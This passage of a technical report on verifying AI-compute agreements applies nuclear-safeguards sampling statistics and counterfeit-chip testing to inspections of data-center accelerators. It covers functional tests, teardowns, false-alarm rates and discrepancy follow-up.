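The operator still has reason to worry that the inspectors' software could leave something in the server's firmware that later sends out secrets. The inspectorate worries that the operator will tamper with the software to make replicas pass. Both sides could examine the source code in advance and prepare several identical drives together. On the day of the inspection, inspectors would pick one at random for the test, and the operator would keep another to study afterwards. Nothing that stores data should leave the building until both sides have checked that it contains only the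 agreed results.

Cankaya's design for monitoring computing work follows a similar principle. The operator's confidential data never leaves the site, even in encrypted form, and the other side receives only what both agreed to disclose. Monitoring is harder than checking hardware because it requires examining the work itself. A hardware check can start with an empty server, so confidentiality is one of the easier objections to answer.

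### On the spot, in an isolated room or from a distance

Inspectors can test a server where it stands or move it to a shielded room with its own power and cooling. They can also use remote attestation, which means requesting signed reports over a network without visiting.

| Method | Main advantage | Main weakness | Cost (the two times are guesses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the spot | Covers the whole sample within days | Inspectors may overlook a hidden cable or radio | About 90 minutes per server |
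| Isolated room | Cuts off outside help most reliably | Moving heavy servers risks damage and takes time | Perhaps half a day per server |
| Remote attestation | Can cover every accelerator every day | Measures neither speed nor memory, and a distant accelerator can answer | Almost nothing per server |

Testing a few servers in an isolated room does not make up for weak isolation of the others. If replicas with hidden connections can pass when tested in their racks, 20 tests in an isolated room have only an 18 per cent chance of including at least one of 125 such replicas. Adding the 24 teardowns raises the chance to 36 per cent. It seems better to isolate all 205 servers properly in their racks, for instance by sliding each one out to look for extra cables and checking for radio signals. Inspectors could keep the room for servers that gave doubtful results.

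Remote attestation removes the sampling problem, because if all 100,000 accelerators report every day, the selection probability is 1. But the reports do not show where the accelerators are. To estimate their distance, the inspectorate could measure the delay in each reply, as Avellar describes for export controls. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so an accelerator 5,000 km away adds at least 50 milliseconds to the round trip. One 50 km away adds only half a millisecond, which ordinary network delays could easily hide. Avellar also notes that the method gives little information about chips in shipping or storage, and the replicas in the Supermicro case were allegedly in a warehouse.

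Remote attestation also relies heavily on the manufacturer. Nvidia runs the services that verify reports, supply the reference values and check whether certificates are still valid. Intel warns customers that its own verification service cannot confirm an Nvidia accelerator when Nvidia's service is down. An outage is only a minor problem for an inspector on site, who can save the signed reports and check them later. The manufacturer's honesty is a more serious concern. If China were inspecting a data center in the United States, it would have to trust an American company to keep its signing keys from the U.S. government.

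For this reason, Cankaya argues that verification should not depend on a single chain of trust. Seals and signing keys would be useful but never the only defence, and each side would distrust any chip it did not make itself, even after inspection. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* similarly proposes six largely independent layers of verification. Security features inside the chips are only one of these layers, and the paper warns that insecure chips may have to be replaced before that layer can work.

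I think this view is right for inventory checks too, and it is a reason to keep all seven steps even where one looks sufficient. An operator who steals signing keys still has to pass the timed computation, and one who arranges outside help still has to get past the isolation. The inspectorate should pass a server only if its identity, signed report, memory, speed and power draw all agree. If it cannot trust the manufacturer, it can drop the signed report and still have a useful test. But the sampling plan should never count a signed report alone as a functional test.

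## Taking sampled accelerators apart in a laboratory

A functional test shows what an accelerator can do, but not how it is built. The plan for the illustrative site therefore sends 24 of the 229 sampled servers to a laboratory to be checked for hidden alterations, such as a disabled monitoring feature, and for shortfalls too small for the functional test to detect. This sample is enough to find a change that affects a tenth of the servers, but it will usually miss a rarer one.

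### How a teardown differs from nuclear analysis

Nuclear inspectors need very little material for laboratory analysis. Nuclear Engineering International describes a way of sampling uranium hexafluoride in which alumina pellets hold up to a few hundred milligrams of uranium. The sampled cylinder can hold more than two tonnes and stays in use. Inspectors ship the sample under seal, usually to the IAEA's laboratories at Seibersdorf in Austria. According to the IAEA, staff there screen the samples, distribute them to a network of laboratories and archive them.

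Laboratory analysis of nuclear material repeats the measurement that inspectors can make on site, but more precisely. A teardown, by contrast, does not measure an accelerator's speed, and the accelerator cannot be run afterward. Inspectors should therefore give each of the 24 servers a functional test before sending it to the laboratory, which raises the number of functional tests from 205 to 229.

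A gram of well-mixed powder represents the whole drum, but one accelerator reveals much less about the other seven in its server, because the operator may have altered only some of the eight.

The operator also loses the hardware. At MIRI's 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, 24 accelerators cost $750,000, and all 192 accelerators in the 24 servers cost $6 million. The agreement should fix the compensation in advance so that the operator has no reason to negotiate over each accelerator. Inspectors could bring replacements, since one missing accelerator may keep the other seven in its server out of use.

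Laboratory results also come late. According to an early IAEA article, destructive analysis could not reveal an abrupt diversion of plutonium in time because of transport delays. Likewise, an operator with 1,000 stolen H100s might exceed MIRI's proposed training limit before a laboratory finished its analysis. Teardowns are better suited to detecting alterations that stay in place for years.

### From X-rays to circuit layers

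A laboratory should start with the examinations that do least damage:

| Step | What it can show that a functional test cannot | Main equipment | Effect on the accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examining the outside | Markings that someone has sanded off and replaced | Microscope and solvents | Little, apart from the solvent tests |
| X-ray and acoustic imaging | Extra or missing chips, and signs that someone has opened the package | X-ray machine and acoustic microscope | None, if the X-ray dose is low enough |
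| Opening the package | The maker's marks on the processor and memory | Tools or chemicals to remove the cover, and an optical microscope | Destroyed |
| Imaging the circuit layers | Added or altered circuits | Scanning electron microscope | Destroyed layer by layer |

Curtiss-Wright's *Verification of Authenticity* (2020), a defence supplier's procedure for checking parts bought from independent distributors, details most of these steps. To check a part for resurfacing, the laboratory examines it at no less than 20x magnification and soaks a few specimens in a solvent at 105 °C for 45 minutes. The solvent test doesn't work on packages with metal lids.

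The laboratory X-rays the accelerator and compares the size of the die (the piece of silicon that carries the circuits) and the wiring around it with those of a genuine part. An accelerator's package usually holds a large processor die and several stacks of memory. A functional test measures how much memory responds but would miss an extra chip that stays inactive during the test, while X-rays might reveal such a chip. Acoustic microscopes use sound waves to find gaps between the materials in a package, which may mean that someone has opened it and glued it shut. The laboratory can return the accelerator to the operator after either examination, as long as the X-ray dose stayed within the manufacturer's limit.

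The laboratory then removes the cover and looks for the manufacturer's logo, a date and the number of the mask set (the stencils used to make the chip). Altered firmware can report a false model name without changing these marks, because they are in the metal. In many large processors the circuits face downwards, so the laboratory has to detach the die to see them. It does the same for the memory, which may come from another manufacturer.

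These marks don't always settle which model an accelerator is. Manufacturers often sell the same silicon as several models, disabling more of it in the cheaper ones, and the marks on these models may be identical. Counterfeit parts cause a similar problem. ACT's *AS6171 Comparison to AS6081* (2017), a test laboratory's guide to two standards for detecting counterfeits, recommends electrical tests for finding factory rejects, because rejects carry genuine markings and may look fine until someone measures their performance.

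This weakens one assumption behind the 24 teardowns, that a teardown would expose any falsification. If an operator substitutes a slightly slower model made from the same silicon, opening the package may reveal nothing, and the inspectorate would do better to run more functional tests.

Imaging the circuits takes far more work. The laboratory strips the die layer by layer and scans each one with an electron microscope. Companies already do this to investigate failed chips and gather evidence for patent disputes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides the check into two parts. The laboratory must first check that the chip's layout matches the one the manufacturer claims, and then that the claimed layout matches the claimed design. For the second part, it can reconstruct the circuit from the images or rerun the software that produced the layout. Rerunning the software takes a lot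 of computing power, since chip designers may use 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores at once for a single design.

A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, with features measured in nanometres. The paper suggests saving time by stripping many copies of the chip at once, each to a different layer. For a 100-layer chip, one complete set of images would use up 100 accelerators, worth about $3 million. The images would show whether the factory built the intended design. But each would come from a different accelerator, so if the operator had altered one of them, the laboratory would notice only if it had stripped that one to the altered layer.

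Imaging only the part of the chip that matters, such as the security module that signs reports, would be cheaper. The laboratory could also image the memory that holds the first piece of firmware to run. That firmware is supposed to check itself, so a malicious version could hide its own changes from a signed report.

Even perfect images may not reveal every alteration. Cankaya points to an experiment in which researchers hid an alteration by changing the dopants, the impurities that control how silicon conducts, without adding circuits or changing the layout. Cankaya considers such a change nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* is more hopeful, citing earlier work suggesting that stripping selected parts of a chip could expose even some alterations to its analogue behaviour.

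How much this matters depends on who controls the factory. Dopants go in during manufacture, so a government with its own chip factory could change them, but an operator who buys accelerators from a foreign company would need help from that company's factory.

### Sample sizes in electronics testing

Electronics buyers have had to decide for years how many parts to destroy in testing. SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes AS6081 for distributors and AS6171 for test laboratories, both for parts that might be counterfeit. The *AS6171 Test Methods Standard* (2016) applies in particular when nobody can trace a part back to its manufacturer.

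Curtiss-Wright's procedure refers to AS6081 for most of its tests. The table gives the company's sample sizes for a delivery of ten or more parts with the same date code; if there are fewer parts than the number shown, the company tests them all. The last column is calculated for a large delivery and assumes that the test detects every bad part.

| Test | Parts tested | Share of parts that must be bad for a 90% chance of testing one |
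|---|---|---|
| Documents and packaging | All | One bad part is enough |
| Detailed look at the outside | 122 | 1.9% |
| X-ray | 45 | 5% |
| Dimensions | 20 | 11% |
| Opening the package | 3 | 54% |
| Electron microscope image of the surface | 1 | 90% |

This is close to a nested sampling plan. PJLA's *AS6171 Working Document* (2023), a checklist for accrediting laboratories, shows that AS6171 works the same way. Laboratories begin with the cheapest effective tests, and if they find even one suspect part, they stop testing until the customer decides what to do.

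Opening three parts makes sense if most parts in a bad delivery are bad, which is plausible when a counterfeiter has supplied the whole reel. It makes less sense against an operator who knows how many accelerators the laboratory will open and can keep the altered share low. Some buyers open more, and a Boeing supplier clause requires two parts or 1 per cent of the lot, whichever is greater. At the illustrative site, 1 per cent would be 1,000 accelerators, worth about $31 million.

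For a test of the metal on a part's leads, Curtiss-Wright tells laboratories to pick parts that looked different from the rest under the microscope. An inspectorate could likewise add a few suspicious accelerators to its random specimens. It should leave these out when it calculates the detection probability, because the formula is valid only if every item had the same chance of selection.

In the briefing *SAE AS6171*, Azarian (2022), chair of the committee responsible for the standard, explains that the version then in force did not cover tampered parts, which someone has deliberately altered to do something hidden or to perform differently than expected. The committee was developing a method that looks for unwanted behaviour in circuits recovered from the chip. The sample sizes above were therefore chosen to catch substitutes, and an inspectorate looking for disabled monitoring features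 cannot simply copy them.

AS6171 does include an estimate, of a kind nuclear planners would recognise, of how well a set of tests identifies counterfeits. The target for the default set is an average confidence of 65 per cent across the relevant defects. If each teardown of an altered accelerator had an independent 65 per cent chance of revealing the alteration, the illustrative site would need 36 teardowns instead of 24. But 65 per cent is a target, and Azarian says the field still needs unbiased data on how well the tests work.

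### What 24 teardowns can find

If the operator has altered all eight accelerators in each of 1,250 servers, the number the plan assumes, opening just one accelerator from each of the laboratory's 24 servers gives a detection probability of about 92 per cent. If the operator has altered only 125 servers in this way, the probability falls to 21 per cent.

The chance of detection falls much further if the operator alters one accelerator in each affected server, because the laboratory then has only a one in eight chance of opening the altered one. The next table compares three ways of choosing specimens, assuming that the laboratory recognises every altered accelerator it examines.

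| Specimens | 1,250 servers, all eight altered | 1,250 servers, one altered | 125 servers, all eight altered | 125 servers, one altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One accelerator from each of 24 servers | 92% | 26% | 21% | 3% |
| All eight from each of 24 servers | 92% | 92% | 21% | 21% |
| One accelerator from each of 192 servers | Over 99% | 91% | 86% | 21% |

The last two plans both use 192 accelerators, but taking one from each of 192 servers does about as well or better in every case. The difference is greatest when the operator has altered whole servers, for the same reason that testing one server in each of many racks is better. Taking accelerators from more servers need not cause much more disruption, because inspectors are already shutting down 229 servers for functional tests and could remove an accelerator from most of them at the same time.

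If the inspectorate treats each altered accelerator as lost to monitoring and keeps the goal quantity at 1,000, it needs about 230 specimens from different servers for a 90 per cent chance of detection. This holds whether the operator has altered one accelerator in each of 1,000 servers or all eight in each of 125. The specimens would make up 0.23 per cent of the site's accelerators and cost about $7.2 million. An operator with a site worth $3 billion could afford that, especially with compensation, but producing 230 complete sets of circuit images would be a huge job for any laboratory.

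Sampling is impractical for finding a single altered server. As with a single stripped fuel assembly, inspectors would have to examine 90 per cent of the stock for a 90 per cent chance of finding it, which means taking apart 11,250 servers. If a handful of altered accelerators could defeat an agreement, the agreement needs another safeguard, such as cameras that would record someone opening a server.

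A laboratory could still get a lot from a modest number of specimens by copying the electronics industry. For example, it could X-ray 230 accelerators, open 24 of them and image the circuits of three:

| Examination | Accelerators | Altered accelerators needed for a 90% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray | 230 | 1,000, or 1% |
| Opening the package | 24 | About 9,100, or 9% |
| Imaging the circuit layers | 3 | About 54,000, or 54% |

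The operator would get 206 of the accelerators back. The plan would be good at detecting extra chips and swapped packages that are visible on an X-ray. With only three sets of circuit images, it would detect hidden circuits reliably only if more than half the accelerators had them.

That weakness matters less than it seems. A hidden circuit has to be there when the factory makes the chip, and every chip from the same masks will have it, so the best place to look is the factory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that inspectors evaluate chip designs and confirm that a small number of randomly selected chips match them. A small sample can be enough at the factory, but it works much less well in a data center, where the operator may have altered only some of the accelerators.

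Baker suggests inspecting chips for tampering after manufacture, including soon after production. Inspectors would choose chips at random by their identifiers, and the operator would have to provide access to those specific chips. Video surveillance of storage and transport could record tampering as it happens.

### Reference specimens and custody

Curtiss-Wright warns that its tests may not distinguish authentic parts from counterfeits unless it has a genuine part for comparison or help from the manufacturer. The genuine part should date from about the same time as the specimens, because manufacturers revise their chips and change suppliers without changing the model name. If the site bought its accelerators over three years, the inspectorate may need several genuine parts for a single model.

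If a state distrusts the manufacturer, the inspectorate could buy reference accelerators through ordinary dealers, preferably before anyone knew how it would use them. An operator would find it hard to tamper with purchases it did not know about. But if the factory had put a hidden circuit in every chip, the reference chips would have it too, and only a comparison with the design would reveal it.

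If no reference exists, the laboratory can compare the specimens with one another. AS6171 allows this as a last resort, and the laboratory must report which comparison it used. Differences would show that the operator had altered some of the accelerators, but not which were genuine. If all the specimens had the same alteration, they would match.

Teardowns could also help calibrate the functional test, as destructive analysis does for nuclear measurements. According to an early IAEA article, measurements that leave the material intact have limited the growth in laboratory samples, but inspectors have to calibrate them with standards that laboratories usually analyse destructively. If 24 accelerators pass the functional test and the laboratory then finds two substitutes among them, the inspectorate learns that the test can miss substitutes and has some evidence of how far to trust its other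 results.

The main risk in moving an accelerator from the server to the laboratory is that someone swaps it. The operator might replace an altered accelerator with a genuine one, or a hostile inspector might replace a genuine one with an altered one to fake a violation. Inspectors should choose the accelerator before the operator can touch the server. They should then photograph its markings and put it in a container that both sides seal. Both sides should be present when the laboratory breaks the seals.

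Disputed results are harder to resolve for accelerators than for nuclear material. A nuclear laboratory can keep part of a sample for a second analysis, but an accelerator can't be put back together once it has been taken apart. The laboratory should therefore record each step on video and keep a second accelerator from the same server under seal, although the second may be genuine even if the first was not.

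The inspectorate also has to account for the accelerators it samples, because inspection could otherwise become a way to divert them. Sampled accelerators come off the operator's list when they leave the site, and the laboratory should certify that they were destroyed or returned.

### Trade secrets and a laboratory both sides trust

The circuit designs are the manufacturer's secret, not the operator's, so the company with the most to lose may not be a party to the inspection. Opening an accelerator reveals little that a competitor could not learn by buying one and opening it. Comparing the images with the design is more sensitive, because the manufacturer has to hand over files that customers never see. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* acknowledges this drawback but suggests that it may be smaller than it looks, partly because thieves have reportedly already taken much of the design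 information for leading AI chips. Limiting the comparison to the security module would reduce what the manufacturer has to disclose.

A laboratory that can image a security module might also be able to extract the signing key inside, so the manufacturer should revoke the key of every accelerator sent there and issue new keys to any that come back.

Sampled accelerators could go to a network of laboratories like the IAEA's, but a government may refuse to let advanced accelerators leave the country. A nuclear precedent for this case is the on-site laboratory at the Rokkasho reprocessing plant in Japan, which the IAEA (2012) describes as a joint facility. A joint laboratory for accelerators could be built near the data center, with staff from both sides watching every step and both sides' seals on the door at night.

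AS6171 requires laboratories to be accredited under ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing laboratories. Accreditation would help to show that the staff are competent, but it doesn't make a laboratory neutral, and someone could program a microscope's computers to show images of a genuine chip.

The inspectorate can check for this by sending the laboratory a mix of accelerators it knows to be genuine and accelerators it has altered itself, labelled only with code numbers. If the laboratory recognised ten out of ten altered accelerators, the inspectorate could be 90 per cent confident that it would recognise at least 79 per cent of similar ones. The accelerators for the trial would cost about $310,000, and the inspectorate could then use a measured detection rate instead of assuming that teardowns are perfect.

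Cankaya would distrust another state's chips even after inspection, and quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system". He would reserve laboratory inspection for simpler parts, such as the optical splitters that copy network traffic. Inspectors could take these away without warning.

This is a strong argument against using teardowns to certify that an accelerator will protect an adversary's secrets or report its own use accurately. Checking an inventory is less demanding, because the laboratory only has to establish that the package contains the declared processor and memory, with no visible additions. X-raying and opening the package is usually more useful for this than imaging a hundred layers.

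## Judging the results and following up discrepancies

After the tests, the inspectorate at the illustrative site has functional results for 229 servers and laboratory results for 24 of them. If every server passes, it has to say what that proves. If some fail, it has to find out whether the cause is fraud, a fault or its own measurement error. Most of the concepts for interpreting the results come from IAEA practice, but the figures for accelerators are illustrative calculations.

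### What a clean result supports

If all 229 servers pass, the inspectorate can state that, had the operator replaced at least 125 servers with replicas, the inspection would have had a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one. This statement applies only to a diversion of that size and kind, and it is true only if the tests recognise replicas as well as the plan assumed.

How sure we should be that nothing is missing after a clean result also depends on how likely a diversion seemed beforehand, so a 90 per cent chance of detection does not make us 90 per cent sure. If we ignore false alarms, an honest operator always gets a clean result, while an operator who has diverted the goal quantity gets one 10 per cent of the time. An observer who thought diversion as likely as not should therefore lower that estimate from 50 to about 9 per cent, and one who started at 10 per cent should lower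 it to about 1 per cent.

The same clean result supports much weaker statements about other diversions:

| What the operator might have done | Chance that the inspection would have found it |
|---|---|
| Put replicas in place of 125 servers (1,000 accelerators) | 90% |
| Put replicas in place of 63 servers (about 500 accelerators) | 69% |
| Put replicas in place of 13 servers (about 100 accelerators) | 21% |
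| Disabled a monitoring feature in all the accelerators of 125 servers | 21% |
| Kept 1,000 accelerators at a site it never declared | 0% |

The chance of finding disabled monitoring features is low because, in this plan, only the 24 teardowns can reveal them.

A clean result also covers only what happened before the inspection. Reardon, Mullen and Harms (1981), in *Calculation of Parameters for Inspection Planning and Evaluation*, studied plants that make low-enriched uranium fuel. They concluded that inspectors who measure pellets just before they go into the fuel rods can detect partial and bias defects that arise before that point. Inspectors would probably miss later defects without an added measure such as surveillance. Likewise, an operator can remove chips from a server the day after it passes, and only seals, cameras or another visit would reveal that.

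A clean sample also does not show that the list was complete, because inspectors cannot sample a building they do not know about. Baker recounts that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections, and that governments responded by greatly strengthening the nuclear verification system.

The IAEA therefore bases its conclusion about a state on inspection samples together with the state's own reports, open sources such as satellite images and trade records, and information from other governments. An inspectorate for accelerators would need similar sources before it could draw any conclusion about a country's whole stock.

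### False alarms across the sample

With the 9 per cent threshold, an honest server sets off an alarm in 0.135 per cent of functional tests. If 200 honest servers are each tested once, the chance of no alarms is 0.99865²⁰⁰, or about 0.76, so an honest operator has about a 24 per cent chance of at least one alarm.

The risk of a false alarm is much higher if inspectors apply the same threshold to each accelerator. With 1,600 accelerators in 200 servers, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 88 per cent, and inspectors should expect two. A threshold of 12 per cent for single accelerators would reduce that chance to about 5 per cent. Inspectors would lose little ability to detect defects, since a missing accelerator or one that runs at half speed would still fail.

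Raising the threshold for whole servers is less attractive. A threshold of 10.4 per cent reduces the chance of a false alarm somewhere in 200 tests from 24 to 5 per cent, but it also reduces the chance of identifying a server that is really 10 per cent short from 63 to about 44 per cent. The IAEA keeps its false alarm rate low to limit the number of differences it has to investigate, which makes sense if each investigation is expensive. For servers, the first stage of an investigation is just another run of the same test, so the inspectorate can keep the lower threshold and repeat the test after an alarm.

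Three more runs take less than two hours. If the error varies at random from run to run, the average of the three has a standard deviation of about 1.7 per cent, so inspectors can set the threshold for the average at 5.2 per cent. A server with no shortfall will almost always pass, and one that is 10 per cent short will fail again 99.7 per cent of the time.

Repeating a test doesn't help against errors that stay the same from run to run, so inspectors should change something before repeating it, for instance by improving the cooling or using a second copy of their own equipment.

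### Broken accelerators

Broken accelerators will probably cause more alarms than measurement error will. If 1 per cent of an honest operator's accelerators are broken, as in the earlier illustration, about 7.7 per cent of servers contain at least one, and inspectors will find about 18 such servers in a sample of 229. An operator who had removed one accelerator from each of 1,000 servers would produce almost the same result.

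If the operator lists its broken units in advance, the inspectorate needs an explanation only for accelerators that failed after the list was made. If a broken accelerator waits 30 days for repair on average, about 33 of the site's 100,000 fail each day. In a two-day inspection, inspectors should then find about one new failure to explain in the sampled servers, instead of 18. An honest operator would have less than a 1 per cent chance of five or more new failures in that sample.

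An operator might try to conceal the theft of 1,000 accelerators by listing them as broken. The inspectorate therefore has to treat the units listed as broken as a separate stratum and check that they exist. A powered test won't work on broken units, but inspectors can compare serial numbers, look at repair orders that predate the announcement of the visit, and send a few units for X-ray. If the operator lists 2,000 broken accelerators and half are dummies, a random sample of four has a 94 per cent chance of including at least one dummy.

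Servers on the list can stay in the main sample with a lower declared content. A server with one declared failure should show seven working accelerators and an eighth that is genuine but does not respond.

### From an alarm to a finding

In IAEA usage, a discrepancy is an inconsistency in an operator's records, or between the records and what inspectors observe. Many discrepancies have innocent causes, but one that nobody can explain may lead the agency to determine that material is missing. An anomaly, which is more serious, is an unusual condition that might result from diversion or that prevents the agency from reaching a conclusion.

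An inspectorate for accelerators could handle an alarm in five steps:

| Step | What inspectors do | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Retest | Repeat the functional test under better conditions | Whether the first result was a random error |
| Costlier test | Open the server, then send a suspect accelerator to the laboratory | Whether the hardware is genuine |
| Follow-up sample | Draw more servers at random | How many others have the same defect |
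| Explanation | Ask for repair, purchase and shipping records | Whether an innocent cause fits the evidence |
| Report | Record every alarm and how it ended | Which discrepancies remain open |

Inspectors should guard the suspect server from the first alarm and keep the freeze on movements until they have finished the follow-up sample. Otherwise the operator could alter the evidence during the hours of retesting.

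Whether a discrepancy could be innocent depends on the kind of defect. Carelessness can explain a dead accelerator, a wrong label or a slow server, but not a steel block under a heatsink. A single replica of that kind therefore proves falsification, however widespread the follow-up sample shows the falsification to be.

Inspectors who find one defect still know very little about how many the site holds. If they find one replica among 229 tested servers, the best estimate for the site is about 55, but the true number could plausibly lie between 3 and 250 (a 90 per cent confidence interval), and the upper end is twice the goal quantity. If they test another 1,000 servers and find four more replicas, the estimate is still around 50, but the range narrows to roughly 20 to 105. The IAEA likewise calculates a separate follow-up plan when it finds a defect in its original sample.

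A smaller follow-up can be enough if the first defect has a plausible innocent cause. Suppose one server is missing an accelerator and the operator blames a clerical error. Inspectors draw another 229 servers, and all pass. If the operator had falsified 125 servers, the chance of finding no more than one among the 458 inspected would be about 5 per cent, so the inspectorate can reasonably treat the case as isolated.

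Inspectors should also check the servers most like the defective one, such as those from the same delivery or the same technician's shift. These checks are the quickest way to find more defects. But they tend to find more than a random sample would, so the inspectorate should leave their results out when it estimates the total number of defects at the site.

The operator may refuse to cooperate with a follow-up, perhaps because it would interrupt important work. The IAEA's examples of possible anomalies include denial of access, tampering with its equipment and failure to reach an inspection objective for any reason. An inspectorate for accelerators likewise needs to treat a refusal as a possible anomaly. If a refusal only made the result "inconclusive", an operator with something to hide would refuse every time.

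### Adding up small shortfalls

Tests of single servers can miss a loss that an operator spreads in small amounts across many servers. Suppose every server at the site is 1 per cent short, so that the site is missing 1,000 accelerators, which equals the goal quantity. With a random error of 3 per cent, such a server sets off the 9 per cent alarm only about once in 260 tests. Inspectors would see at least one alarm in 54 per cent of inspections, compared with 24 per cent for an honest operator, and any server they retested would probably pass.

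The IAEA has a second test for this, which pools the results. For each item in the sample, inspectors subtract the measured value from the declared one. They average these differences and multiply by the number of items in the stratum. The result, the D statistic, estimates how much is missing in total:

D = N × (sum of declared − measured values) / n

In the example, each server is short by 0.08 of an accelerator on average, so D is about 12,500 × 0.08 = 1,000. Random errors partly cancel in an average, so with 200 tests the standard error of the mean is 3 / √200, or 0.21 per cent. The 1 per cent shortfall is about 4.7 standard errors from zero. If the inspectorate sets the alarm at three standard errors, or about 640 accelerators, it has a 96 per cent chance of detecting the loss.

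That advantage depends on errors being independent. Burr and colleagues give the standard deviation of D, for errors that do not grow with the size of the item, as:

σ_D = N × √(σ_R² / n + σ_S²)

σ_R is the random error and σ_S the shared, systematic error. More measurements shrink only the random part. With a shared calibration error of 2 per cent, the standard error of the mean rises from 0.21 to about 2 per cent. The 1 per cent shortfall is then only half a standard error from zero, and the chance of detecting it falls from 96 per cent to less than 1 per cent. Testing all 12,500 servers would not help.

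To keep a 90 per cent chance of detection with 200 tests, the inspectorate would have to hold the shared error below about 0.1 per cent. It could try to measure that error with servers it knows to be genuine, but those also differ from one another by about 3 per cent, so it would need more than 900 of them. This seems unachievable in any inspection of accelerators. Reardon and colleagues found a similar problem in nuclear inspections. When an operator hid diversion in a whole plant's measurement errors, the detection probability tended to fall below the planned one unless the plant was small or the measurements were very good.

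Several studies examine when pooling beats testing items one at a time. *Optimal Data Verification Tests* treats the problem as a game in which one side reports a set of figures and the other checks some or all of them. It proves that the D test is best when inspectors check either every figure or just one. Between those extremes, the D test is still best if the total falsification is small, but probably not if it is large.

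Burr and colleagues compare the two tests on a stratum of 200 items, with 30 in the sample and large measurement errors:

| Items falsified | Detection probability, items one at a time | Detection probability, D statistic |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 30 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 40 | 0.06 | 0.14 |

The D statistic does better as the falsification spreads, but this is weak evidence in its favour. The example sets the alarm for D at one standard deviation, which honest data would exceed about 16 per cent of the time, so a detection probability of 0.15 is no better than chance. (For 10 falsified items, the paper prints 0.65 for D and 0.27 for single tests, then calls D the weaker of the two. The figures were probably swapped.)

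Inspectors can apply both item-by-item tests and the D statistic to the same measurements. *Optimal Tests for Verification Sampling Plans* (Krieger and Avenhaus, 2019) compares each approach alone with the two together, using mathematical analysis and simulation. *The effectiveness of sampling plans*, by Krieger and co-authors, finds the D statistic better at detecting bias defects and examines whether adding it would let the IAEA take smaller samples without reducing detection probability.

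For accelerators, the saving would be small at best. The threat of replicas sets the total sample at 229 servers, and pooling doesn't make inspectors more likely to draw a replica. Pooling might replace some of the 24 teardowns that guard against slight shortfalls, but only if the shared error were tiny. Single tests also work well when the shortfall is spread over fewer servers. If 2,500 servers hold a variant that is 5 per cent slower, the average shortfall is again 1 per cent, but 200 single tests have about a 98 per cent chance of raising at least one alarm.

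Calculating D still takes no extra effort, so the inspectorate should do it after every visit. If D is far from zero but every server passes, the inspectors should first suspect their own calibration.

### An operator who takes unequal amounts

The nested plan assumes that the operator falsifies every affected item by the same amount, but an operator who knows the plan might vary the amount. Krieger and colleagues test this with a pond of 2,000 spent fuel assemblies, each containing 2 kg of plutonium. For a 50 per cent target, the plan assigns 97 assemblies to tomography, 162 to the digital viewing device and 59 to the quick one. The operator takes four pins from each of 21 assemblies and 30 pins from each of ten others, a total of exactly 8 kg of plutonium.

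They calculate a detection probability of 0.91 if inspectors draw the tomography sample first, and 0.85 if they draw the digital device's sample first. Both are far above the target, because this operator has falsified 31 assemblies when four would have been enough.

The difference between the two figures seems to come from a mistake. The calculation for 0.85 leaves out the chance that tomography detects one of the ten assemblies with 30 missing pins. Including that chance gives 0.91 in either order, so inspectors can draw either sample first.

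Krieger and colleagues leave open whether some other unequal scheme could beat the plan. In this pond, the operator can beat it by taking 95 pins from each of four assemblies and four from a fifth, again 384 in total. The quick device detects none of these removals, and only tomography detects the four-pin removal. Against this scheme, the plan's detection probability is about 45 per cent, below the target of 50.

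The weakness comes from rounding. Four assemblies stripped of 95 pins each yield only 380 pins, so the planners assume that the operator has to strip a fifth assembly. But the operator needs only four more pins, and taking those is much less risky than stripping another assembly.

Planners can close this gap by using the exact ratio, 384 / 95 = 4.04, instead of rounding it up to 5, and doing the same for the other tests. The plan then becomes 99 assemblies for tomography, 217 for the digital device and 3 for the quick one, and the inspection takes about an hour longer. If the instruments have sharp detection limits, no mixture of removals can beat such a plan, because every pin the operator takes reduces the chance of escaping detection by at least a fixed proportion, whichever assembly it comes from.

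The rounding hardly matters at the illustrative site, where the operator needs 143 servers instead of 142.9, but it would matter for a goal quantity of a few servers.

Similar reasoning applies to a functional test whose chance of detecting a shortfall rises gradually with the shortfall's size. If errors are independent, the operator does best to find the shortfall that yields the most capacity relative to the risk of detection and repeat it in every falsified server. Planners can therefore keep the equal-diversion assumption, as long as they check the plan against a range of shortfalls, not just those at the tests' nominal limits.

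### Mixed stocks and unequal items

An operator can also take material from more than one stratum. Krieger and colleagues consider a pond with 217 assemblies that contain 1.5 kg of plutonium each and 297 that contain 3 kg each. They plan for a 90 per cent chance of detecting the loss of 8 kg from either group alone. If the operator takes 2 kg from the first group and 6 kg from the second, the chance of detection is 88.1 per cent.

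They then add one quick measurement and three of each slower kind in both groups. This restores 0.9 for every split in whole kilograms, but a split of 4.5 and 3.5 kg still gives only 0.898. They suspect some plan needs less measurement time and call for an efficient way to find it.

Rounding causes most of this shortfall too. The second group's plan rounds up the number of assemblies the operator must strip for 8 kg from two and two-thirds to three, while 6 kg takes exactly two. A loss of two percentage points would rarely change anyone's judgement of an inspection. The effect shrinks further when the goal quantity is spread over many items. If the illustrative site had two strata of 6,250 servers, each would need a sample of 115. An operator who took half of the 1,000 accelerators from each stratum would have about a 31 per cent chance of escaping detection in each, and so about a 10 per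 cent chance of escaping it in both.

Putting unlike items into one stratum does more damage. Norman and colleagues study this for nuclear material whose mass varies from item to item because no production process is perfectly even. They assume that the operator empties as few items as possible. The number of items the operator needs to empty, the sample size the inspectorate should use and the selection probability it achieves are then all uncertain. They judge a plan by its average sample size, as a measure of cost, and its average selection probability, as a measure of effectiveness.

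Suppose half of the 12,500 servers have a capacity of 4 H100-equivalents and the other half 12. The average is still 8, so the formula still gives a sample of 229 servers. But an operator who takes only the large servers needs 84 instead of 125, which lowers the selection probability from 90 to 79 per cent.

| Remedy | Servers to draw |
|---|---|
| Keep one stratum and plan for 84 falsified servers | 338 |
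| Make two strata and plan for each separately | 169 large and 58 small, so 227 |

Separate strata restore the 90 per cent with slightly fewer tests than the original plan.

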